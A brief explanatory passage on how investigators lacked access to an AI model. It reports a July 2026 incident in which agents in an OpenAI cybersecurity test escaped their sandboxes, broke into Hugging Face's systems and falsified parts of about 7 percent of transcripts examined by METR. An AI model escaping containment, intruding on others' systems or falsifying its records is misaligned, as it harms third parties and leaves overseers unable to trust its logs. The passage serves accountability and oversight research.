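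Even investigators invited by a developer may not get access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Without the model, the investigators could not compare those transcripts with its activations or find out which stage of training had produced the behaviour.
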